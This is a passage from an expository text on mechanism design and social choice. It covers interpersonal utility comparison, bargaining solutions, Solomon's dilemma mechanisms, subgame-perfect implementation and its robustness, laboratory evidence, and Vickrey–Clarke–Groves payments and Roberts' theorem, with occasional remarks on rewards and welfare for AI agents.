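Multiplying B's utilities by two or by a third is the kind of change in the first row. A rule that must be unaffected by such changes can be neither the sum nor maximin. Even if the designer knows how strongly each agent feels by its own standards, dictatorship is still the only possibility unless the designer relaxes independence. The usual way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is therefore to compare utilities between agents, but equilibrium play does not reveal those comparisons.

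The parallel with implementation is inexact because Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings of the options, while a social choice rule only lists the acceptable ones. Such a rule can avoid dictatorship by listing several options as acceptable, as the king-maker rule does.

### Fixing the scale in advance

The designer could fix the comparison in advance instead of trying to learn it from the game. If the designer decides that B's preferences always count as 3 for x and 5 for y, the three states become one and the sum always selects x. This is reasonable if there is good outside evidence of what the outcomes mean to each agent. Without such evidence, the scale is only the designer's choice. Payments can provide a scale if a unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

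Ranks are a common way to measure who is worst off. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026) studies housing cooperatives in Uruguay, where families help construct a building and then divide the apartments without prices. The paper treats a family as worse off the lower it ranks the apartment it gets, so one family's third choice counts the same as another's. Its rule uses lotteries and first minimises the highest probability that any family gets its least preferred apartment. In preference data from 24 cooperatives, some family risked getting its last choice in 22 under the probabilistic serial rule, a standard lottery method, and in three under the paper's rule. However, fewer families could expect their first choice under the paper's rule.

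A scale based on reported ranks also gives agents a reason to misreport. Suppose a rule minimises the worst rank any family receives, and then the number of families at that rank. Families 1 and 2 rank three apartments a, b, c, and family 3 ranks them c, a, b. The worst-off family can get its second choice at best, so family 3 gets c and a coin toss decides which of the others gets apartment a. If family 1 falsely reports the ranking a, c, b, then b appears to be its last choice, and the rule gives it apartment a for certain. Demeulemeester and Pereyra show more generally that minimising the worst rank is incompatible with even weak forms of strategy-proofness, the requirement that honesty be a dominant strategy.

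### Normalising each agent's range

Another reply is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, and add them up. This removes the difference between the three states. In each state, x scores 1 for A and 0.6 for B, while y scores 0.4 for A and 1 for B, so x has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.4.

But the result now depends on z, which nobody proposes to choose. Suppose z is worth 2 to B instead of 0, while x and y are still worth 3 and 5. B's range shrinks from 5 to 3, and its score for x falls to (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. Now y wins by 1.4 to 1.33, although neither agent values x or y differently. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that this violation of independence makes the ranking open to manipulation.

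The normalised sum is ordinal, since B's new attitude to z changes its choices between lotteries. But it is not monotonic. When z is worth 2 to B, the rule selects y. If z's value to B falls to 0, y is still B's favourite and A's preferences are unchanged, so y has not fallen relative to any outcome or lottery in either agent's ranking. The rule nevertheless switches to x, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

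Normalising also faces a moral objection, because it assumes that every agent has the same amount at stake between its best and worst outcomes. If the choice between x and y would make or ruin A's livelihood but only mildly inconvenience B, rescaling removes the difference that a utilitarian cares about.

### When the designer wrote the rewards

Multiplying all of an AI agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves its best strategies unchanged, so even a designer who wrote the reward functions may not know how to compare rewards between agents. A developer who wants B to prefer y to x can give x and y rewards of 3 and 5, or of 6 and 10. B should act the same way in both cases, but the choice determines whether x or y has the larger total. If different developers supply the agents and a platform maximises total reward, each developer can give its own agent more influence by using larger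 numbers.

In a game from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, two agents must make matching choices. One match pays them 4 and 1, the other pays 2 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects the first match, while maximising the lower payoff (maximin) selects the second. Maximising the product of expected payoffs selects a fair coin toss between the two matches, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. The researchers warn that developers who train their agents separately may choose different welfare functions, so that the agents fail to match when they meet. The disagreement also depends on the units used for each agent's rewards. If we double the second agent's rewards, the matches pay (4, 2) and (2, 4), and they tie under both the sum and maximin.

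A designer who maximises the sum of rewards maximises whatever the rewards measure, such as the number of parcels delivered. That may be a good goal, but whether it is also welfare depends on whose welfare is in question. When agents act for owners, their rewards are a proxy for what the owners want. Hall and colleagues show that, in a sufficiently varied setting, the sum of these proxies ranks outcomes correctly only if they match the true costs up to a common factor and a constant for each agent. Rewards do not meet this condition merely because the designer wrote them.

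The rewards are even weaker evidence about the agents' own welfare. Wang and colleagues' finding about tedious work shows that a model's rewards may not match even its preferences, let alone its welfare.

### Equality without comparisons

Some egalitarian rules need no common scale because each agent judges the shares by its own preferences. Suppose A, B and C are to divide 30 apples and 30 pears. A thinks an apple is worth two pears, B thinks a pear is worth two apples, and C values them equally. Here are two efficient divisions:

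| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-income market | 20 apples | 20 pears | 10 apples, 10 pears |
| Egalitarian-equivalent division | 18 apples | 18 pears | 12 apples, 12 pears |

In an equal-income market, everyone has the same budget and prices adjust until demand equals supply. Apples and pears cost the same here, and each agent can afford 20 pieces of fruit. No agent envies another, because each could have bought any other agent's share.

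The second division uses an idea from Pazner and Schmeidler (1978). *On the Fairness Literature* explains that an allocation is *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is a reference bundle that every agent finds exactly as good as its own share. Here the bundle is 12 apples and 12 pears. A finds it exactly as good as its own 18 apples, B finds it exactly as good as its own 18 pears, and C's share is the bundle itself. This division is also envy-free.

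Now suppose A comes to value an apple at three pears. Every bundle that A ranked no higher than its apples before still ranks no higher, so neither division has fallen in anyone's ranking. A monotonic rule that accepted one of them before must still accept it.

No-envy passes this test because it compares an agent's share only with the other shares in the same division. If the share has not fallen in the agent's ranking relative to any alternative, it has not fallen relative to those other shares, so no new envy can arise. The no-veto-power condition holds automatically when agents divide goods, so the no-envy rule is implementable with three or more agents. The rule that accepts all envy-free and weakly efficient divisions is implementable for the same reason.

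The equal-income market also passes in this example, since A still buys 20 apples. In general, though, it needs a correction, which Maskin and Sjostrom describe for competitive markets. If a good is cheap, an agent's budget may cover more of it than exists. A change in the agent's preferences over these impossible purchases can then upset the equilibrium, even though no feasible outcome has fallen in the agent's ranking. Restricting agents to bundles that do not exceed the total supply makes the rule monotonic.

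Egalitarian-equivalence fails because A now considers 12 apples and 12 pears worth only 16 apples, less than the 18 it has. No other reference bundle works, because this is the only one that B and C both find exactly as good as their own shares. The rule must therefore reject a division that has fallen in nobody's ranking, so no mechanism implements the rule in Nash equilibrium. This is a loss for an egalitarian. The equal-income market leaves C with a third of everything, which C could have had without trading, while A and B gain from their unusual tastes. The egalitarian-equivalent division gives C part of that gain.

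The failure depends on which preferences are possible. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) describes mechanisms that are both egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof when agents want one of several identical objects and can pay. Some of these mechanisms produce envy. In one example, an agent who values an object at 5 buys it for 5, while an agent who values it at 10 gets nothing. Both are as well off as they would be with no object and no payment, but the second would rather buy the object for 5.

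An envy-free result doesn't guarantee an even-handed procedure either. When one agent divides and the other chooses, neither envies the other. But a divider who knows the chooser's tastes can keep most of the gains by offering two shares that the chooser finds almost equally good. *On the Fairness Literature* points out that the equilibrium outcomes therefore depend on who plays which role, even though the no-envy criterion treats the agents alike.

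### Bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory offers further ways to divide a gain between two parties. Each starts from what the parties would get if they failed to agree:

- **The Nash solution** maximises the product of their gains.
- **The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain.
- **The egalitarian solution** gives them equal gains.

The egalitarian solution is not ordinal, because doubling B's utilities changes which outcome gives equal gains. Such changes do not affect the other two solutions. For example, with z as the disagreement outcome, the product is higher for x than for y in state 1 (15 to 10), state 2 (30 to 20) and state 3 (5 to 3⅓).

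A rule can be ordinal and still not be implementable in Nash equilibrium, as Vartiainen (2006) shows in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*. Two players divide a cake, and each cares only about its own share. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives each half. Suppose player 2 becomes risk-averse, with a utility of √(s/2) from a share s. Risk aversion makes lotteries less attractive, so any lottery that player 2 ranked no higher than half the cake still ranks no higher. The even split has therefore not fallen in either player's ranking, and a monotonic rule must still select it. But the Nash solution now gives player 2 only a third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails in the same way, since player 2's share falls from a half to about 0.38.

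The Nash solution is not monotonic, which explains Vartiainen's impossibility result for two-party bargaining. Any implementable rule that is efficient and symmetric must accept the Nash outcome, but to be monotonic it must sometimes accept other outcomes too. The smallest such rule accepts every efficient outcome that both players like at least as much as tossing a coin for the whole cake. When both players are risk-neutral, it accepts only an even split. When player 2 is risk-averse as above, it accepts any division that gives player 2 between a quarter and a half.

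Naeve (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution is Nash Implementable*, objects that such negative results are misleading. Naeve shows that the Nash solution is monotonic and implementable when the problem is analysed in terms of utilities and the status quo is held fixed, like an initial endowment. The two results rest on different assumptions about what is given. A designer who can hand out shares of a cake but does not know what they are worth to the players faces Vartiainen's problem. Economists have also avoided the negative results by using staged games, some of which implement the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

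The "multimatum" is a recent staged game in which two agents choose from a continuous range of policies without using money. *Compromise by "multimatum"* measures an agent's satisfaction with a policy by the fraction of all policies that the agent likes no better than that one. The compromise is the policy that maximises the lower of the two scores, so it is a form of maximin with a scale built from rankings. In the game, the first agent proposes a set of policies. The second either picks one or answers with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick.

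Suppose the policies run from 0 to 1, the first agent wants 0 and the second wants 1. If the first agent proposes all policies from 0 to s, the second can accept and pick s, or it can counter with the policies from 1 − s to 1, from which the first agent will pick 1 − s. The second agent therefore accepts if s is at least ½. Any other offer would lead to a policy above ½, so the first agent offers the policies from 0 to ½, and the second picks ½. The paper proves that the game fully implements the compromise, provided that each agent would prefer some small change from the compromise policy.

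A one-stage game could not do this. If the second agent's ideal policy moves from 1 to ½, the policy ½ rises to the top of the second agent's ranking and stays where it was in the first agent's. Monotonicity would require the rule to keep accepting ½, but the compromise moves to ⅓, where both agents score ⅔. The second agent gets a policy it now likes less than ½ because its ideal has moved closer to the first agent's.

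The multimatum's weakness as a moral rule is that its outcome depends on how the designer measures sets of policies. The designer can measure a set by its length along the line or weight some policies more heavily than others. With ideal points at 0 and 1, the compromise is the policy that has half of the total weight on each side. If half the weight lies below 0.1, the compromise is 0.1. The paper proves that a suitable choice of weights can make any efficient policy the compromise, unless that policy is either agent's overall favourite. It describes its own scale as pragmatic and acknowledges that it has not solved the ethical problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

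## Giving to the rightful claimant: Solomon's judgment

In the Bible, two women each claim to be the mother of the same child, and King Solomon must decide between them. He wants to give the child to its mother because it is hers, whether or not she would be happier with it than the other woman would be. This goal concerns entitlement, so it is not welfarist. Solomon orders his servants to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give it to her rival instead, and he concludes that she is the mother.

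Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, points out that this worked only because the women were shortsighted. Solomon announced one rule and then applied another, giving the child to the woman who had just renounced it. If both women had expected this, both would have renounced it. Artemov calls them Ann and Beth and gives them these rankings:

| | Ann, best to worst | Beth, best to worst | Solomon's goal |
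|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: Ann is the mother | child to Ann, child to Beth, cut | child to Beth, cut, child to Ann | child to Ann |
| State 2: Beth is the mother | child to Ann, cut, child to Beth | child to Beth, child to Ann, cut | child to Beth |

Each woman most wants the child for herself. The mother would rather lose the child than have it cut in two, and the impostor has the opposite preference.

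The goal nevertheless violates Maskin monotonicity. From state 1 to state 2, "child to Ann" stays first in Ann's ranking and rises from last to second in Beth's. Although it falls in neither woman's ranking, it satisfies Solomon's goal in state 1 but not in state 2. Therefore, no one-shot game with these three outcomes can achieve the goal in Nash equilibrium.

### A price that only the mother would pay

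Jacob Glazer and Albert Ma proposed a solution in 1989 that adds money and assumes that the mother would pay more for the child than the impostor would. Suppose the child is worth 100 to the mother and 40 to the impostor. The game has two stages:

1. Ann concedes or claims the child. If she concedes, Beth gets the child and nobody pays.
2. If Ann claims, Beth accepts or challenges the claim. If she accepts, Ann gets the child and nobody pays. If she challenges, Beth gets the child and pays 70, and Ann pays a fine of 5.

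To solve the game, start with Beth's choice and work backwards:

| | Beth's choice if Ann claims | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Challenging gives 40 − 70 = −30 and accepting gives 0, so she accepts | Claiming gives 100 and conceding gives 0, so she claims |
| State 2 | Challenging gives 100 − 70 = 30 and accepting gives 0, so she challenges | Claiming gives −5 and conceding gives 0, so she concedes |

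The mother gets the child in both states, and nobody pays anything.

This solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each agent's plan is best from every point in the game onwards, including points that are never reached. Nash equilibrium alone would not be enough, because it also allows an outcome in which the impostor gets the child. In state 1, Beth could threaten to challenge if Ann claims. Ann would then lose 5 by claiming, so she concedes, and the threat costs Beth nothing because she never has to carry it out. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because carrying out the threat would cost Beth 30.

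The payments matter more here than the stages. Beth prefers "child to Ann, with no payments" to buying the child for 70 in state 1, when the child is worth 40 to her, but not in state 2, when it is worth 100. Allowing payments therefore makes "child to Ann" fall in Beth's ranking from state 1 to state 2, so the goal becomes monotonic and a one-shot game can achieve it. In this game, both women move at once, and Ann has a third option, which is to buy the child for 70 whatever Beth does. If Ann buys, Beth pays 5 if she challenged and nothing if she accepted. In state 1, Ann's best response to a challenge is to buy, for a gain of 30, and Beth's best response to that is to accept and avoid the fine. The only equilibrium has Ann claiming and Beth accepting. In state 2, buying would leave Ann 30 worse off, so she concedes as before.

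Both games require the king to know a price between the two values. If the child were worth 80 to the impostor, she would pay 70. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, show that the king does not need such a price if the woman who values the child most knows that she does. Mihara (2011), in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma*, gives a simpler method. Each woman says whether she wants an auction. If only one does, she gets the child free. If both do, each pays an entry fee of, say, 5 and makes a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the child and pays the lower bid.

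In such an auction, each woman does best to bid her true value, because her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. The mother would win at a price of 40, leaving her with 55 after the fee, so she asks for the auction. The impostor would lose and still pay the 5 fee, so she stays out, and the mother gets the child for free. The king needs to know only that the two values differ by more than the fee. Mihara also shows that the women cannot gain by bribing each other to depart from this equilibrium.

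### Stages, dominated strategies and small chances

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that staged games can implement a much wider range of goals. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a two-agent version with money. Both agents announce the state, and if they agree, the designer carries out the goal for that state. If they disagree, one of them becomes the test agent and chooses between two options that it would rank differently in the two announced states. Its choice shows which announcement fits its preferences. The test agent pays a large fine whatever it chooses. The other agent receives a large bonus if the choice matches its announcement and pays a large fine if it doesn't.

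Disagreement cannot be an equilibrium, because the test agent could avoid its fine by agreeing. Agreement on a false state cannot be one either, because the other agent could announce the true state and collect the bonus. Truthful agreement is therefore the only possible equilibrium. The method works for any rule that selects one outcome per state and never calls for unlimited payments, provided that at least one agent's preferences differ between any two states.

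When the outcome that should be chosen changes, Nash implementation requires someone's ranking of the old outcome against another to reverse. A staged game can instead use a reversal between two other outcomes, if a suitable chain of choices connects them to the old one. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen used this idea to state a condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient for subgame-perfect implementation with three or more agents. The exact condition for two agents is still unknown, according to *Compromise by "multimatum"*.

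Ruling out weakly dominated strategies removes the bad equilibrium in the two-stage game. This is the same refinement that made the five-agent Borda example implementable. In state 1, Beth never does better by planning to challenge than by accepting, and she does worse if Ann claims. The general proof for this refinement uses infinite chains of dominated strategies, but there is a simpler mechanism for two agents dividing goods. Maskin and Sjostrom find it disturbing that an agent's only reason to report its own preferences truthfully in this simpler mechanism is that the other agent might use a dominated strategy.

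*Virtual implementation* requires the right outcome only with a probability close to one. Suppose that when the women agree that Ann is the mother, Solomon uses a lottery that gives Ann the child with 98 per cent probability, gives it to Beth with 1 per cent and cuts it with 1 per cent. Beth may ask him to replace the chance of cutting with a further chance for Ann. She wants this change if she is the mother, because she would rather lose the child than have it cut, but not if she is the impostor. The original lottery therefore falls below the alternative in Beth's ranking when she, rather than Ann, is the mother, as monotonicity requires. With at least three agents who evaluate lotteries by expected utility and are never indifferent among all the options, the same idea makes every ordinal rule virtually implementable.

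Artemov objects that this method may end with the child being cut even when both women tell the truth, and that society might refuse to carry this out. Artemov instead uses short delays in place of small chances. The proposal assumes that a mother who must lose the child wants her rival to receive it soon, because the king's custody is bad for the child, while an impostor wants her rival to wait. Suppose Ann is the true mother but both women name Beth. Beth then receives the child after a short delay, which Ann can halve by changing one of her reports. Ann prefers the shorter delay, so she has a reason to break the false agreement. The delay can be as short as the designer likes, but the mechanism also needs a contest over who names the higher number and a threat of death for everyone.

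### When entitlement leaves no trace in preferences

The designer does not observe who the mother is in any of these games. The two-stage game identifies who would pay 70, which gives the right result because the mother would pay that much and the impostor would not. A designer can therefore implement a non-welfarist goal when the morally relevant fact is reflected in someone's preferences. Artemov notes that the biblical story does not support the assumption about payment, since the impostor may want the child just as much as the mother does.

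If the child were worth 100 to both women in both states, Beth would always challenge and Ann would always concede, so Beth would always get the child. No other price or mechanism would help, because the women's preferences are the same in both states and only ordinal goals can be implemented.

Spite can also make willingness to pay an unreliable sign of motherhood. *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* suggests that the false mother wants to deprive her rival and does not value the child itself. An impostor who does value the child at 40 would still gain 10 by challenging if she would pay another 40 to keep it from its mother. Poverty, on the other hand, can prevent the real mother from challenging. If Beth is the mother but cannot raise 70, Ann can safely claim the child.

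*A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) proposes a mechanism that does not measure willingness to pay and requires only the claimants' rankings of the outcomes. It uses two rounds of claims and a threat to take the object away from all claimants. The paper applies the mechanism to disputes over internet domain names and impersonation on Twitter. The mechanism still works only if the rightful owner's preferences differ from those of the other claimants.

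Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, consider claimants whose preferences do not differ. Nash implementation is then impossible, so they look for a difference between telling the truth and inventing a lie. In their opening example, two exam invigilators overhear someone whisper to a student. The one who dislikes the student reports the message as "α = 3". The one who likes the student reports it as an instruction to solve α + 1 = 4 first. The second report is more believable, because the first invigilator could have heard the equation and solved it, while the second has not seen the exam and could hardly have guessed the equation from the answer alone.

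Glazer and Rubinstein create the same asymmetry between honest and dishonest claimants by designing descriptions of who deserves a prize. But their method assumes that liars follow a known procedure and do not think about how the judge will compare the two stories. A claimant who understood the judge's reasoning could sometimes tell a lie that made the honest claimant look like the cheat. Other research relies on hard evidence, which limits the lies an agent can tell regardless of what the designer does. A birth record could help Solomon even if both women wanted the child equally.

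### Slight doubts about the state

Staged games can fail when agents are slightly uncertain about the state. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a sale in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the designer wants the price to equal the true value. The buyer announces the value and pays it unless the seller challenges an announcement of 10. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

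This works when there is no uncertainty. A buyer who values the good at 14 would rather buy it for 6, a gain of 8, than take the coin toss, which is worth 7. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a false announcement, instead of 10. A buyer who lies ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If the true value is 10, the buyer prefers the coin toss, worth 5, to buying for a gain of 4, so the seller has no reason to challenge.

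Now suppose each party has a signal of the value that is almost always right, and the buyer's signal is much more accurate. If buyers were always honest, a seller with a high signal who heard "10" would conclude that its own signal was wrong and would not challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal would gain by saying "10". So honesty is not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. With a different pattern of rare errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges.

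Aghion and colleagues prove that if a staged mechanism with finitely many moves and states implements a goal that violates Maskin monotonicity, some arbitrarily small doubts will give it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. They cite a similar result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely for equilibria without dominated strategies.

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, reply that people usually know their own preferences. If they do, any mechanism in which two agents each move once, one after the other, still works when each has small doubts about the other's preferences, though longer mechanisms often do not. The two-stage game for Ann and Beth has this form. Suppose Ann is the mother but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Beth will challenge. Claiming is still worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5 = 98.95 to her. If she is the impostor and is 99 per cent sure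 of a challenge, claiming costs her 4.55 on average, so she concedes.

The reply is weaker when the claimants infer the property's value from each other's behaviour. If Ann's unexpected claim convinced Beth that the object was worth 100 to her, Beth's threat to challenge would become credible, and Ann might give up the object even though it was hers. The one-shot game in which Ann can buy avoids this problem because it has no bad Nash equilibrium.

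Learning can also fail to remove bad equilibria. In *Splitting the Baby in Two*, Ponti finds that earlier solutions to Solomon's dilemma work when players learn by choosing their best reply, but not under some evolutionary dynamics. The reason may be that, as in the two-stage game, Beth loses nothing by keeping her threat while Ann concedes, so experience gives her little reason to drop it.

### Renegotiation

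The threats in a mechanism no longer deter agents who can bargain to avoid them. Suppose that in state 2 Ann falsely claims the child and Beth is about to challenge. If Beth challenges, she will gain 30 and Ann will lose 5. Both would do better if Beth paid Ann 20 to withdraw her claim, which would leave Beth with 80. If Ann expects such a settlement, she gains by making a false claim.

Maskin and Sjostrom explain that this problem is especially serious with two agents. If the agents always renegotiate to an efficient result and can move money freely between them, whatever one loses the other gains, so the designer cannot punish both. Refining Nash equilibrium then does not help. A third party can help by receiving the fines, because it will not agree to a settlement that takes the money back. It need not know the state. When at least three agents are dividing goods, and under mild assumptions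 about how they renegotiate, such a mechanism can implement any efficient ordinal rule that selects one outcome per state and gives everyone something.

The designer may also be tempted to renegotiate. Maskin and Sjostrom note that a designer who sees unexpected messages may prefer to abandon the announced rules, as Solomon did. Agents who expect the designer to relent will not fear the punishment.

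### Laboratory tests

People do not always behave as staged mechanisms require. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which Moore and Repullo's mechanism failed to produce honesty in a substantial number of cases, even when both parties knew the good's exact value. Participants with pessimistic beliefs told many of the lies.

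In the two-stage game, whether a fine works depends on how likely Ann thinks Beth is to challenge. With a fine of 5, an impostor in Ann's position expects to gain by claiming if she thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that Beth will fail to challenge. A fine of 300 would deter her unless she put that chance above 88 per cent. But it would also make a true mother concede if she thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that Beth would challenge by mistake.

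*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested a three-stage mechanism in which a buyer announces a good's value and the seller may challenge the announcement. A challenged buyer pays a fine and receives an offer to buy at a price slightly above the announced value. A buyer who has understated the value should accept. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller is fined as well. In the experiments, buyers retaliated against legitimate challenges by refusing offers that would have benefited them, and sellers were reluctant to challenge false announcements.

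Large fines make this retaliation cheap relative to the harm it does. Suppose a buyer values a good at 14 but announces 10, the fines are 9 each, and the offer after a challenge is 11. Refusing costs the buyer 3, but it costs the seller 29, because the seller loses the price of 11 and the buyer's fine of 9 and must also pay a fine of 9. A buyer willing to give up slightly more than a tenth of a unit to take one unit from the seller will refuse. If both fines double, the seller's loss rises to 47 while the buyer's cost stays at 3. A seller who expects retaliation will accept 10 instead of challenging the lie.

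Ann has no move after Beth's challenge in the two-stage game, so she cannot retaliate in this way. Fehr and colleagues developed a version of the three-stage mechanism that uses retaliation to encourage challenges. It makes sellers feel aggrieved just when they should challenge a false announcement, and it achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

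## Total cost and heaviest load: assigning tasks with payments

Payments helped Solomon because they showed how much each woman wanted the child. They can also make it possible to implement the utilitarian sum, which no mechanism could do when the designer knew only the agents' rankings. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) applies this idea to networks of computers. Computers on the internet belong to different owners and will probably serve those owners' interests, so a designer who wants to divide work among them has to give the owners a reason to cooperate.

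In Nisan and Ronen's model, n machines must carry out a set of tasks. Each machine privately knows how many hours it would need for each task. Its utility is the payment it receives minus the hours it works, so an hour of work costs every machine one unit of money. Here is a case with four machines and four tasks:

| | Hours needed per task | Assignment with the lowest total | Assignment with the lightest heaviest load |
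|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 | four tasks, 4 hours | one task, 1 hour |
| Machines 2, 3 and 4 | 1.1 | no tasks | one task each, 1.1 hours each |
| Total hours | | 4 | 4.3 |
| Heaviest load | | 4 | 1.1 |

A utilitarian designer wants the first assignment, and an egalitarian who cares about the burden on the busiest machine wants the second.

### Money as a common scale

An agent's preferences are *quasi-linear* if its utility is the value it places on the outcome plus any money it receives, or minus any money it pays. Money then measures how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* (2007) calls the existence of such a measure an assumption, though fairly reasonable in many circumstances.

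The earlier division between A and B shows what the assumption adds. A values x at 5 and y at 2. B values them at 3 and 5 in state 1, and at 6 and 10 in state 2. If these numbers are amounts of money, switching from x to y costs A 3, and B would pay up to 2 for the switch in state 1 and up to 4 in state 2. So the designer can offer B the switch at a price of 3, and B will accept only in state 2, when y has the larger sum.

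### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The same idea works for the machines. Suppose the designer asks each machine for its times and gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time. If the designer pays nothing, every machine will claim to be very slow. If the designer pays each machine for the hours it reports, machine 1 will exaggerate, reporting just under 1.1 hours if it knows the others' times.

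William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that remove the reason to lie. The designer chooses the assignment with the lowest total of reported hours and pays machine i

pᵢ = hᵢ − (the hours that the other machines report for the tasks they get),

where hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the other machines' reports. Subtracting the machine's own work gives its utility:

hᵢ − (machine i's true hours + the other machines' reported hours).

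Machine i cannot influence hᵢ, so it does best when the total in brackets is as small as possible. If it reports its true times, the designer minimises this total. A lie can only lead to an assignment with the same total or a higher one. This holds whatever the other machines report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

The usual choice for hᵢ is the lowest total that the others could achieve without machine i. In the example, the others would work 4.4 hours without machine 1 and none with it, so machine 1 receives 4.4. The others work 4 hours with or without machine 2, so machine 2 receives nothing. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças, 2020) describes the result as a separate second-price auction for each task. The fastest machine gets the task and is paid the second-lowest reported time.

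Machine 1 therefore gets all four tasks, earns 4.4 for 4 hours of work, and gains 0.4. If it reported 1.2 hours per task, it would lose the tasks and the gain. If it reported 0.5 hours, nothing would change. If machine 2 reported 0.9 hours, it would win every task at a payment of 1 per task and lose 0.1 on each. With n tasks and n machines, machine 1 gets all n tasks, however small its advantage.

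Nisan and Ronen prove that honesty is the only dominant strategy in this mechanism, but the mechanism also has Nash equilibria that assign tasks badly. Suppose machine 2 reports that it needs no time, and the other machines report ten hours per task. Machine 2 gets every task and receives 10 for each. Machine 1 could take a task only by also reporting zero, and it would then be paid nothing, so it has no reason to change its report. The total is 4.4 hours instead of 4. Every machine in this equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, so the designer gets the right assignment if agents avoid such strategies. Whether language models avoid them has to be tested by experiment.

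### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that little besides the sum survives when the designer wants honesty to be a dominant strategy. The theorem allows payments and assumes quasi-linear preferences, at least three outcomes that the rule sometimes selects, and unrestricted valuations, meaning that each agent may place any value on any outcome. Write vᵢ(a) for agent i's value for outcome a. The rule must then always select an outcome that maximises

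λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + c(a),

where the weights λᵢ are fixed in advance, none is negative and at least one is positive, and c(a) is a fixed bonus for outcome a. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, add that the bonuses disappear if the rule treats all outcomes alike. With equal weights and no bonuses, the rule is the utilitarian sum.

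Mishra and Sen present the theorem as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money. Payments let the designer spread the weights over all the agents instead of having to give one agent all the power.

Maximin is not an affine maximiser, and the division between A and B shows why payments cannot implement it. Suppose again that A values x at 5 and y at 2. If B values x at 3 and y at 5.5, maximin selects x, because the lower value is 3 in x and 2 in y. If B values x at 1 and y at 3, maximin selects y, because the lower value is 1 in x and 2 in y. In a truthful mechanism, the extra price that B pays for y must be the same in both cases, because if it depended on B's report, B would report whatever made y cheapest. But B will accept x in the first case only if the extra price is at least 2.5, and y in the second only if it is at most 2, so no price works for both.

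Maximin depends on how well off B is overall, but B's choices depend only on the differences between its values for outcomes. Adding the same amount to B's value for every outcome doesn't change its behavior. Arrow's problem had the same structure when the designer could compare agents' gains but not their levels of utility, and the result there was also a weighted sum. Mishra and Sen use this connection in their proof. They show that a truthful rule that treats outcomes alike implies a ranking of lists of utilities. This ranking is continuous, respects weak Pareto efficiency and doesn't change when a separate constant is added to each agent's utilities, so it must be a weighted sum.

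An egalitarian designer who knows in advance that B is poor can still give B's values double weight and adjust the payments to match. But the weight has to stay the same whatever B reports, so the designer cannot change it according to how badly off B turns out to be.

### The price of honesty

The designer's payments can exceed the agents' costs. In the task example, the designer pays 4.4 for work that costs 4. If machine 1's rivals needed three hours per task, the designer would pay 12. The excess can be much larger when an outcome needs several agents. Suppose a message can travel over three links that cost their owners 1 each, or over a separate route that costs 10. If any one of the three links were missing, the cheapest route would cost 10. The other two links cost 2, so each owner receives 10 − 2 = 8. The designer pays 24 in total for a path that costs 3, even though the separate route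 costs only 10.

Public projects have the opposite problem, since the designer collects too little. Suppose a bridge costs 120 and three citizens value it at 50 each. Their total value is 150, so the bridge is worth building. Each citizen pays the part of the cost that the others' values do not cover, which is 120 − 100 = 20. The designer collects 60 and must find the other 60 elsewhere. Trade between two parties also needs a subsidy. If a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so the designer must supply 6.

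A different payment scheme would not help. Nisan's chapter proves that, if each agent's possible values form a connected range, the choice rule fixes the payments except for the term hᵢ. The designer could use this term to charge everyone a fee, but a machine with no tasks or a citizen with no use for the bridge would then lose by taking part. So no mechanism of this kind can select the outcome with the largest sum, cover the cost of the bridge and leave every participant at least as well off as before. Someone outside the group has to supply the missing money, and the mechanism does not include that person's loss in the sum it maximises.

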